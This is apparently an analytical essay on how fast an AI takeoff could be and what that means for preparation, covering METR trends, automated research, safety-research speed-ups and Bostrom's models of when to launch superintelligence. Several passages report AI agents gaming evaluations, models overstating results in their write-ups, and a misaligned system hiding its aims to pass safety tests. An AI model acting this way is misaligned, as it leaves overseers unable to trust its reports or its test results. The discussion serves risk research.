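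The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects that the tasks are unlike real work, and estimates that horizons extrapolated from METR's are 33 times as long as those OpenAI records internally.

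A much sharper break appears in pretraining loss, a model's prediction error before any post-training. OpenAI published this loss for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss, measured in log-perplexity, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

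That doesn't mean OpenAI's models are becoming useful seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. Two indexes of overall capability show no matching change in trend. In a December note summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR staff hypothesise that this gap may arise because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

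The fast decline in loss could also have an ordinary cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 with a model known as Spud. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud as two years of research coming together at once. After the fix, the company could run increasingly large training jobs on chips it already had, a situation much like Bostrom's hardware overhang. On this account, most of the ideas came from people, and the fast decline will end when the backlog is used up. If the loss is still falling at the new rate well after that, gw's explanation will look much weaker.

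### Giving AI the whole research problem

Speed-ups measured on a company's staff don't show how much AI could do without them. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested this by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they can invent one.

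Kirgis and colleagues got a similar result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions whose answers had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. In its November update, METR also added tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

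These results favour Lambert's view that AI automates the narrow parts of research first. But there are few of them, and Epoch AI's comparison was demanding because it used a human method that had worked. People presumably tried many other methods that nobody wrote up, and a typical researcher with the same budget might also have fallen well short of the successful one.

In Anthropic's project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, two researchers spent about a week closing 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. But Anthropic had given the agents a score to maximise, and AI does far better at research when someone has already defined a numerical measure of success. What the agents found also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

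*TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), tests the skill between these extremes, deciding which experiment to run next. On each of eight open-ended AI research tasks, the system being tested designed the experiments and drew the conclusions. The same coding agent always ran the experiments, so better programming couldn't account for a better score. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, and Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. The efficiency of AI systems on the test had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

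This is the best evidence so far against the compute bottleneck. By Whitfill and Wu's reasoning, a one-off saving on experiments isn't enough to overcome the bottleneck, but a doubling every three months could be, if it continues and holds for experiments near the size of the largest training runs. The evidence doesn't address Lambert's argument, because people still chose the eight questions.

### Signs of acceleration that feeds on itself

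METR's comparison of progress before and after October 2025 and the two straight lines through OpenAI's loss data can each show that the pace rose, but not whether it is still rising. A pace that rose again with each generation of AI, after allowing for growth in chips and staff, would be evidence of feedback. A company could test for this by giving the same research projects and the same compute to teams using successive models, and checking whether each new model adds as much speed as the last.

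If Cotra's third step is right, however, a pace that stays at double the old rate would be some evidence of feedback. The difficulty of finding new ideas is rising faster than before, so newer models must be contributing more than older ones to maintain that pace. But companies also keep buying chips to run more copies of their models, and any extra help from those copies would come from spending rather than from the feedback loop. In July, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop was too weak to keep accelerating by itself. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

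The most informative evidence would be generation time, the time between a company's researchers starting to use one model and starting to use the successor it helped build. Growth can't reach a singularity unless generation times keep shrinking. Release dates are a poor substitute, because companies hold some models back and release minor versions of others. Epoch AI also warns that more frequent releases can make progress look faster on some measures when it isn't.

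Almost the only public evidence is gw's guess that OpenAI took five or six months to get from Spud to the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, of which the training run probably took three or four. A single interval can't show a trend. If the next intervals were four months, then three, then two, the case for an explosion would be much stronger, though Ord's warning about early data would still apply. If training runs kept taking three months however good the AI became, growth could still be very fast, but the time between models would have the kind of lower limit that Ord expects. AI companies already have the dates needed to measure these intervals and could publish them without revealing how they train their models.

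## How preparation time depends on the speed of takeoff

People can prepare for superintelligence in the years before takeoff starts and during takeoff itself. How long they have before takeoff depends on when it starts, and how long they have during it depends on its speed. A fast takeoff therefore leaves them little time to prepare beyond the years before it starts.

Before takeoff, researchers can try out safety methods on weaker models, and governments can hire staff and pass laws, but nobody can check that any of this works on the systems that worry them most. During takeoff they can check, and can ask capable AI for help, but only if takeoff lasts long enough for them to learn something and act on it. A takeoff of minutes or days, which Bostrom called fast, is too short for that. A regulator without the legal power to halt a training run won't acquire it in two days, and an AI company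 won't invent and test a new way of supervising its models. They can only use the plans, institutions and methods they already have.

People might be able to exchange some of the time before takeoff for more time during it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests starting the explosion earlier to stretch it out. If developers find better algorithms sooner, fewer remain to be found later, so the software feedback loop can't run as long before a shortage of chips slows it down. Suppose takeoff would then start two years earlier but last three years instead of six months. People would lose two years before takeoff and gain two and a half during it. They would certainly lose the two years, but takeoff might not last as long as forecast.

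### Five years of progress at higher speeds

Suppose a dangerous capability is five years away at today's pace of progress. It would arrive in 2.5 years if progress were twice as fast, in six months if it were ten times as fast, and in one month if it were sixty times as fast. Sixty times is an extreme case, since Davidson and Houlden thought even thirty times was out of reach for current approaches to AI.

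The table shows how many times in a row people could complete each safeguard before the capability arrived. The outside test is assumed to take eleven weeks, as METR's assessment of Anthropic did. The times for a law and a treaty are also assumptions, and many laws and treaties take longer.

| Safeguard | Today's pace (5 years) | 2 times (2.5 years) | 10 times (6 months) | 60 times (1 month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
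| Outside safety test (11 weeks) | 23 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Yearly audit | 5 | 2 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Law (2 years) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Treaty (4 years) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If AI advanced at ten times today's pace, a yearly audit would have only an even chance of falling within the six months. Outside testers could finish their eleven weeks of work, but AI would advance as much in that time as it now does in two years, so their report might describe a system the company had already replaced.

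AI could speed up some of these processes, for instance by running the tests or drafting the law. Others take the same time however intelligent the AI is. Conitzer quotes Anthropic's remark that more intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates" or find out early what a drug does over decades of use.

The table also assumes a constant speed of progress, which makes planning look easier than it would be. If progress stayed at today's pace for two and a half years and then became sixty times as fast, the second half of the journey would take fifteen days. Until the speedup, anyone extrapolating from past progress would have expected that half to take two and a half years.

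### Safety research speeds up, deliberation doesn't

Less calendar time doesn't necessarily mean less safety research, because AI can speed up safety research too. Suppose AI makes capability research *c* times as fast and safety research *s* times as fast. The dangerous capability, five years away at today's pace, then arrives after 5/*c* years. In that time, safety researchers do the equivalent of 5 × *s*/*c* years of work at today's pace.

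| Capability research (*c*) | Safety research (*s*) | Safety research done, in years at today's pace | Time for human deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 years |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 months |
| 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 6 months |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 6 months |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 6 months |
| 60 | 60 | 5 | 1 month |

If *s* and *c* are equal, speed makes no difference to how much safety research gets done. If *s* is larger, more gets done. But the last column depends only on *c*. Even with five years' worth of new safety findings, a company's directors, its government and the public would still have one month to absorb them and decide what to do.

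MacAskill and Moorhouse call this "asymmetric acceleration" and illustrate it with the Cuban Missile Crisis. At ten times the speed, the thirteen-day crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help a lot, but people would still need time to understand the advice and agree on it.

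The ratio measures how much work gets done before the threshold, but not how much is enough. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the gap between what AI can do and people's means of controlling it may widen harmlessly if existing safeguards have a margin to spare, and may already be unsafe even if it stays constant.

### How much AI can speed up safety research

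Most of the evidence for a large *s* comes from problems where a computer can score the answer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents work on ten known faults of language models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistaken beliefs. Each agent devised a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

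For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing methods for seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair to the researchers, who couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran Anthropic's project on weak supervisors. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they conclude that the research bottleneck is moving from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations that agents can't game. On mathematics problems, for example, an agent noticed that the most common answer was often correct, which let it score well without solving the problem of weak supervision.

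*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) explains why designing such evaluations is hard to automate. A capability researcher can train a model, measure its performance and adjust the method, but a safety researcher can't give a possibly dangerous system a real chance to do serious harm just to see whether it does. The safety researcher has to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much they reveal. People often judge this badly, and agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. An AI company could therefore produce five years' worth of safety research in a month and be wrong about the central conclusion, while the formula would count all of that work as progress.

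For similar reasons, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capability research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capability research will become ten times as fast before safety research does, though the forecast was about a week's work and relies on a highly uncertain model. By contrast, *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* reports that AI agents became much more useful over six months, even for fairly conceptual safety work, and expects larger gains in experimental work. Evaluation difficulties can slow capability research too, which would lower *c*. *Can we safely automate alignment research* describes this as somewhat reassuring, but warns that solutions developed in other sciences may arrive too late in an intelligence explosion to help.

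*s* can be large for measurable problems but small for safety research overall. Suppose half of safety research has measurable results and AI makes it a hundred times as fast, while the other half needs human judgement and stays at its old speed. If a company needs both halves, its safety research becomes only about twice as fast. If capability research goes ten times as fast, the company would finish one year's worth of safety research before the threshold instead of five.

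A company that delays safety research can't count on catching up at the last minute by giving it more computing power. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) illustrates this with a scenario based on assumed numbers, in which a company starts by using 5% of its compute for safety research. Moving all of its compute to safety research is a twentyfold increase, but it makes learning only about 2.7 times as fast, because half of the learning doesn't depend on this compute and the other half grows with its square root. At that rate, a company that had skipped a year of safety research would need more than four months to catch up, even using all its compute.

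### Handing over alignment research

Conitzer welcomes help from AI but thinks that *fully* automating alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms. Building an AI to do all the remaining alignment research would be the last alignment work people ever did. If they made a mistake, it would be in the same AI that was supposed to correct it. People would also struggle to follow the process if it moved too fast or required judgements too complex for them. Conitzer considers full automation better than nothing if companies are going ahead anyway, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

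The usual answer is to hand over gradually. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of agents helps people check that the next is safe. This might work if each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, so that the checkers can understand it. If a fast takeoff brings larger jumps between generations, the checkers lose that advantage.

Smaller steps also add risk, because there are more of them. If each handover had an independent 5% chance of letting a dangerous error through, ten handovers would have about a 40% chance of letting at least one through. Gradual handover is therefore safer only if the smaller steps make each check much more reliable. It also helps if people leave enough time between steps to find an error before they build on it.

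### What people can do in advance

If AI will soon do safety research and much else, some work isn't worth starting now. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of searching for new drugs by hand, which later systems may do far better. They would start early on problems that arrive before AI can help with them, and on solutions that become unavailable later or take years to put in place. New treaties take time to negotiate, politicians and company heads serve terms of several years, and people who will make decisions during takeoff need to learn the background first. Letting civil servants use the best current models would also help, since many who work on sensitive matters can't easily do so.

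A deal to share power is one solution that becomes unavailable. While neither the United States nor China knows who will build superintelligence first, each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's later resources to a 20% chance of having everything, so they could agree now to share. Once one of them has won, it no longer has this reason to agree. Making the promise binding is a separate difficulty, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admit is serious.

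People can also try to raise *s* without raising *c*. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, recommends speeding up the uses of AI that reduce risk, including safety research, forecasting and verifying treaties. Developers could collect training data for these tasks, write benchmarks, build usable software and persuade AI companies to set aside computing power. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think this work might bring forward tools with obvious commercial uses by only weeks or months, but neglected tools by many months or even years.

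A few months could change the order in which capabilities arrive. Suppose AI that can help design a dangerous pathogen arrives in month 12, and a system that stops people from ordering the necessary DNA arrives in month 14. If work on the screening system is sped up by three months, it arrives in month 11, before the danger. A company or charity can often speed up a defence alone, whereas delaying the dangerous capability may require many others to agree. Speeding up the defence doesn't help if the same data and tools speed up capability research just as much.

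### Why a slower takeoff may be safer

A company that released a new model every six months would fit five years of present-day progress into each release if the pace of progress rose tenfold, and one year's worth if it doubled. Smaller jumps between releases give people a better chance of seeing a problem in a weak system before it appears in a powerful one.

Developers have so far needed time to fix safety failures as they appear. Conitzer notes that leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and isn't sure that anyone clearly anticipated them. At ten times the pace, these failures would have appeared within about ten weeks, and developers would have had to notice, understand and fix each one while several more were arriving.

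Slower progress also keeps rivals closer together in capability. If a company is six months behind the leader, that gap amounts to half a year of progress at today's pace, but at ten times the pace it amounts to what would now take five years. Ord expects the wider gap to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Outsiders might not notice the gap growing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a rapid takeoff that happens inside AI laboratories before the systems have much effect on the economy, while a gradual one would give governments years to watch and adapt. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to get more visibility into automated AI research now, before they know which kind of takeoff is coming.

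But people may not recognise gradual change as a warning. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this the "boiling the frog" problem. If every advance is modest, there may never be a moment when most people agree that something serious is happening. They suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point, such as when AI has automated half of the labour of machine-learning researchers. The trigger would need a measure that is hard to dispute. Lines of code would be a poor choice because they overstate how much research AI has taken over.

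### Why it may not be

A slower takeoff gives more companies and countries time to reach dangerous capabilities. Suppose three rivals are 6, 12 and 18 months behind the leader. A three-month takeoff would at first involve only the leader, but a three-year takeoff would come to involve all four at the same time. If each had an independent 10% chance of losing control of its AI, the chance of at least one failure would rise from 10% to 34%. The increase could be smaller if the followers learn from the leader's mistakes, or if all four would succeed or fail for the same reasons. The conclusions of Conitzer's game-theoretic analysis depend on whether such risks add up.

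In a slow takeoff, the world also spends longer at the stage where AI is powerful enough to help people do great harm but not yet good enough at preventing it. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a small group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country, and then control the more capable systems that might have restored the balance of power. If misuse had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the total risk would be 2% over one year but 33% over twenty. If better defences halved the annual risk every five years, the twenty-year total would be about 13%, still well above the risk for a single year. A slow takeoff would be safer overall only if it reduced other risks, such as loss of control, by more than it increased the risk of misuse.

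People may also waste the extra years building more capable systems or arguing about whether the danger is real. Some hope to develop AI quickly until it is very useful for safety research and then stop, but *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* warns that the more momentum something has, the longer it takes to stop.

### One actor could still dominate

Slower progress may not prevent one actor from dominating. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) considered a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He argued that a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world on several occasions in the last three centuries. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. A lead of three years would give the same advantage at 10 times the speed,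 as would a lead of about four months at 100 times. Technology companies often have leads of that size, so Kokotajlo put the chance that a single AI project could dominate at 30% or more.

He later found a mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). A lead measured in years shrinks when everyone speeds up. Suppose a rival needs 30 more ideas to reach the leader's present position and finds 10 a year, which puts it three years behind. If public discoveries make everyone ten times as fast, the rival finds 100 a year and needs less than four months. At the new speed, that shorter lead is worth only three years of ordinary progress, while a lead that stayed at three years would be worth thirty.

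The correction depends on rivals sharing in the acceleration. Kokotajlo compares two projects to cars speeding up one after the other towards a motorway. If each relies on its own engine, the second, which starts three seconds later, stays three seconds behind while the distance between them grows. If a wind behind both cars provides most of the push, the gap in seconds shrinks. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano, who had argued for the slow takeoff, agreed that a major country could gain such an advantage in this way but doubted that a company could.

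AI companies now get part of their acceleration from models they haven't released, which rivals can't use. To that extent, a leader could stay the same number of months ahead through a slow takeoff while its lead in capability grew. Publishing research and releasing models would let rivals keep up, but would also help more of them reach dangerous capabilities.

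## Bostrom on when to slow down, from 2003 to 2026

Even if a slower takeoff would be safer, people would die during the delay from illnesses that a superintelligence might have cured. Bostrom has weighed speed against safety since 2003, and his answer depends mainly on whose interests count. He thinks safety matters far more than speed if everyone who could ever live counts. But if only people alive today count, the best delay in his 2026 calculations is often a few years or less, even when the remaining risk of extinction is high.

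### Safety before speed

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from what is lost when space settlement is delayed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would mean that more than ten trillion people never live. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible total well-being, therefore seems to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

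Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, that utilitarians should concentrate on reducing existential risk, the risk that something destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny fraction of the time that extinction would. If people could use the stars for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of the total. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain about as much.

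In the same paper, Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" view, on which extinction is bad only because it cuts short the lives of existing people. On this view, extinction in 2003 would have taken about 40 years from each of six billion people. Bostrom compared that to disasters such as world poverty and disease, which are terrible but don't outweigh everything else. He added that some people then alive might survive until technology could extend their lives enormously, if it came soon enough. Someone who holds this view therefore has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of extinction. Bostrom did not yet try to calculate the balance.

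### Which technology comes first

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed the "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that technology makes possible. If this is right, nobody can block a dangerous technology forever while research continues, but people may be able to influence when it arrives and what arrives before it. Bostrom's policy of "differential technological development" is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them.

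The order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal. Suppose superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology each carry a 10% risk of extinction, and a safe superintelligence could remove the danger from nanotechnology. The total risk is 10% if superintelligence comes first, but 19% if nanotechnology does, because people then face both dangers in turn.

Bostrom also distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk grows with the time people spend in a vulnerable condition. For example, the longer a civilisation goes without being able to deflect asteroids, the greater its risk of being struck by one. A step risk comes from making a transition, and hurrying doesn't necessarily reduce it. Bostrom's example was a minefield, which doesn't become half as dangerous if you run across it twice as fast. Faster progress shortens people's exposure to state risks, but more preparation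 can reduce a step risk. Bostrom thought the step risk from superintelligence was larger than the state risks of waiting, which favoured taking more time.

He applied this reasoning to computer chips. *Superintelligence 27*, a later instalment of the online reading group on the book, summarises his case that faster progress in hardware was probably bad. It would bring AI sooner and let developers build it by brute force, with less understanding. It could also create a larger hardware overhang, making takeoff faster and leaving less opportunity to respond. Cheap hardware would help small projects compete, and he expected these to be less careful about safety. Bostrom saw one advantage in a faster takeoff, because a single project would be more likely to finish first and prevent a chaotic contest among several.

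This verdict rests on the impersonal view, which counts possible future people. Bostrom thought speed was more attractive for people already alive, because most of them would die within a century without better technology. The reading-group summary adds that once society has even a modest chance of greatly extending life by other means, people who care only about those now living should become more cautious about extinction, because there is more to lose.

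### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out the person-affecting view in detail. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die of the disease without it. Waiting for a better surgeon is also dangerous. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a roulette player who put the gun down would be safe, whereas around 170,000 people already die every day. In reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

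His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for about another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

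(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The threshold depends on the 1,400-year estimate. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be 67%. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infectious disease.

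### How long to wait

The choice between now and never leaves out the main reason for a delay, which is that safety research could reduce the risk. Bostrom therefore also calculates how long people should wait if they want to live as long as possible on average:

*t** = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

- *t** is the best wait in years.
- *p*₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
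- *m*₀ is the yearly risk of death before superintelligence, 1/40 or 2.5%.
- *m*₁ is the yearly risk of death after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%.
- *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), where ln is the natural logarithm. A fall of 10% a year makes *r* about 0.105.

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.

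The formula follows from asking whether it is worth waiting a little longer. Suppose the current risk of catastrophe is *p*. Waiting reduces this risk at a rate of *rp* a year. But people also die while they wait, at a rate of *m*₀, which costs them a long life only if the launch would have succeeded. That loss is *m*₀(1 − *p*), minus a small amount, *m*₁, for the life they enjoy during the wait. The best moment to launch is when the gain no longer exceeds the loss:

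*rp* = *m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁, so *p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

People should therefore launch once the risk has fallen to this level, and *t** is the time it takes to fall that far from *p*₀. If there is no safety progress, *r* is zero and the level is again 97%.

The table shows the results for an initial risk of 50%.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | People who die while waiting | Risk at launch |
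|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 years | 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 21% | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 9% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 4% | 1.0% |

The optimal wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If a 50% risk of catastrophe falls by 1% a year, the first year of waiting reduces it by only half a percentage point. During that year, 2.5% of people die, half of whom a launch would have saved, so waiting does more harm than good. If the risk falls by 90% a year, waiting is extremely valuable at first, but the risk soon becomes so low that further waiting gains little. If it falls by 10% a year, waiting remains worthwhile for almost a decade. With a 50% initial risk, the longest optimal wait is about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7% or 8% a year. If the initial risk is very high and safety barely improves, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

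The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It gives everyone a 2.5% risk of death each year, but about 62 million people die each year (170,000 a day), which is about 0.75% of the world's population. Most people are young enough to survive a ten-year wait. Using 0.75% in the formula gives a best wait of about 20 years instead of 9.4 when the risk from AI falls by 10% a year. Twenty years is somewhat too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but the assumed death rate clearly affects the result.

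The 2003 argument gives a much longer wait with the same safety progress. If only humanity's survival counts and other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, people should wait about 38 years, until the risk from superintelligence is just under 1%. With no other dangers and a billion years in which to use the stars, the wait would be about 170 years. These figures assume that safety work reduces the risk by 10% every year of the wait, which is unlikely, but the gap between 9.4 and 170 years comes entirely from a different view of what matters.

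### What people want from a longer life

Bostrom adds several preferences to the model. People may discount the future, caring less about a year of life the later it comes. They may expect life after superintelligence to be better as well as longer. They may also be averse to risk. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, even if winning also paid $10,000.

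The next table shows the best wait in years, calculated from Bostrom's formulas, for the same initial risk of 50%. Each column adds one preference to those in the column before. The calculations assume a discount rate of 3% a year and that life after superintelligence is twice as good as life before it. The degree of risk aversion comes from studies in health economics.

| Yearly fall in the risk | No adjustment | Discounting | Better life | Risk aversion |
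|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 29 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 9.4 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Discounting usually lengthens the wait because it makes the extra centuries of life worth less today. But if life after superintelligence is good enough, impatient people want to reach it sooner. Bostrom says these adjustments leave the basic result intact, which is true in the lower rows. When safety improves by only 1% a year, however, the recommendation moves from an immediate launch to a 29-year delay and back again. People who expect slow safety progress therefore need to be confident about these preferences before they can rely on the model's recommendation.

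The best launch date also varies between people. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. In the model without adjustments, someone expected to live another 10 years should want to wait only about four months, while someone expected to live another 60 years should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom thinks that the old, sick and poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. He argues that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should launch earlier than the average person would want.

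Bostrom considers the objection that about seventy years is a full life and that extra years add little. If this were true, the best wait would be much longer, because the young would risk losing a normal lifespan for a smaller gain. He replies that people may see little value in great age because it now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients over 80, most of whom would give up no more than a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

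### A pause after the system exists

So far Bostrom has assumed that safety improves at a constant rate and that someone could launch superintelligence today. He then divides the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he doesn't define precisely, is ready to deploy. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that point and large-scale deployment.

During Phase 1, researchers can study only weaker systems and don't know exactly how the final one will work. Once it exists, they can test it directly, increase its abilities slowly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects safety to improve very rapidly for weeks or months, then a little less rapidly for about a year. He expects progress then to return to roughly its earlier pace for several years and finally to become very slow, because researchers will have solved the easier problems.

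An example with invented figures shows why this favours a short pause. Suppose the risk is 20% when the system is ready. For three months it falls at a rate of 90% a year, to about 11%. For the next year it falls at 50% a year, to about 5.6%, and after that at only 10% a year. According to the first table, people should launch once the risk is down to 1.0% if it is falling at 90% a year, 3.4% at 50%, and 19% at 10%. The risk stays above the threshold throughout the first two periods but is already below it when the third begins, so the best pause is 15 months.

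If AI becomes safer faster in Phase 2 than in Phase 1, people may also benefit from reaching Phase 2 sooner. When Bostrom lets a single decision-maker choose the length of both phases, the best plan is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means speeding up AGI development (Phase 1) and then pausing (Phase 2).

The length of the pause also depends on what else might kill people during it. If systems close to AGI make biological weapons easier to build or raise the risk of war, waiting becomes more dangerous. Bostrom considers this more likely than a sudden fall in deaths, because new medicines have to pass trials and reach billions of people. But a breakthrough against ageing would mean far fewer deaths during the wait. If he were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait fifty years before launching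 AGI. The deaths from waiting that long would equal less than ten years' worth at today's rates. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change how long to wait more than most of the factors he models in detail.

### Letting tests decide

Bostrom's last model drops the assumption that people know how dangerous the system is. When the system first exists, its risk of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth. The system's chance of failing a test equals its risk at that time, so a system with an 80% risk has an 80% chance of failing.

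The seven possibilities average 50%, and the estimated risk falls to 40% by the first test. Passing that test lowers the estimate to about 24%, because safe systems pass more often, while failing raises it to about 64%. More passes lower the estimate further, but the tests are better at exposing very dangerous systems than at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one.

The best plan is then to let test results determine the launch date, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing. Bostrom finds that this is always at least somewhat better than fixing the length of the pause in advance. The expected delay is usually a year or two, unless the system started out very dangerous. He points out that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

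A more basic difficulty is that a dangerous system might learn to pass safety tests. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, warns that a misaligned superintelligence may know enough about its situation to hide both its aims and its abilities. If the most dangerous systems pass as often as the safe ones, passing is no evidence that a system is safe. Bostrom's model excludes such deception because it assumes that a system's chance of failing a test always equals its risk.

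### Three kinds of pause

A decision-maker in these models picks a date, but nobody has that much control. Bostrom describes three ways a pause might actually happen.

The leading developer could use its lead to take extra precautions until its rivals catch up. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. If the case for caution is strong enough, the competitor might agree to stop as well. But when he wrote, it was unclear who was ahead, and any lead was only a few months. In the example above, a three-month lead would cover the period of fastest safety progress but leave a risk of 11% instead of 5.6%.

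A government moratorium could last longer, but it could also last too long, especially if it came from a popular movement against AI rather than from officials trying to solve a specific problem. A government might instead allow deployment once a system met certain safety standards. Bostrom thinks this could be better in theory, but that the standards would be hard to write precisely enough.

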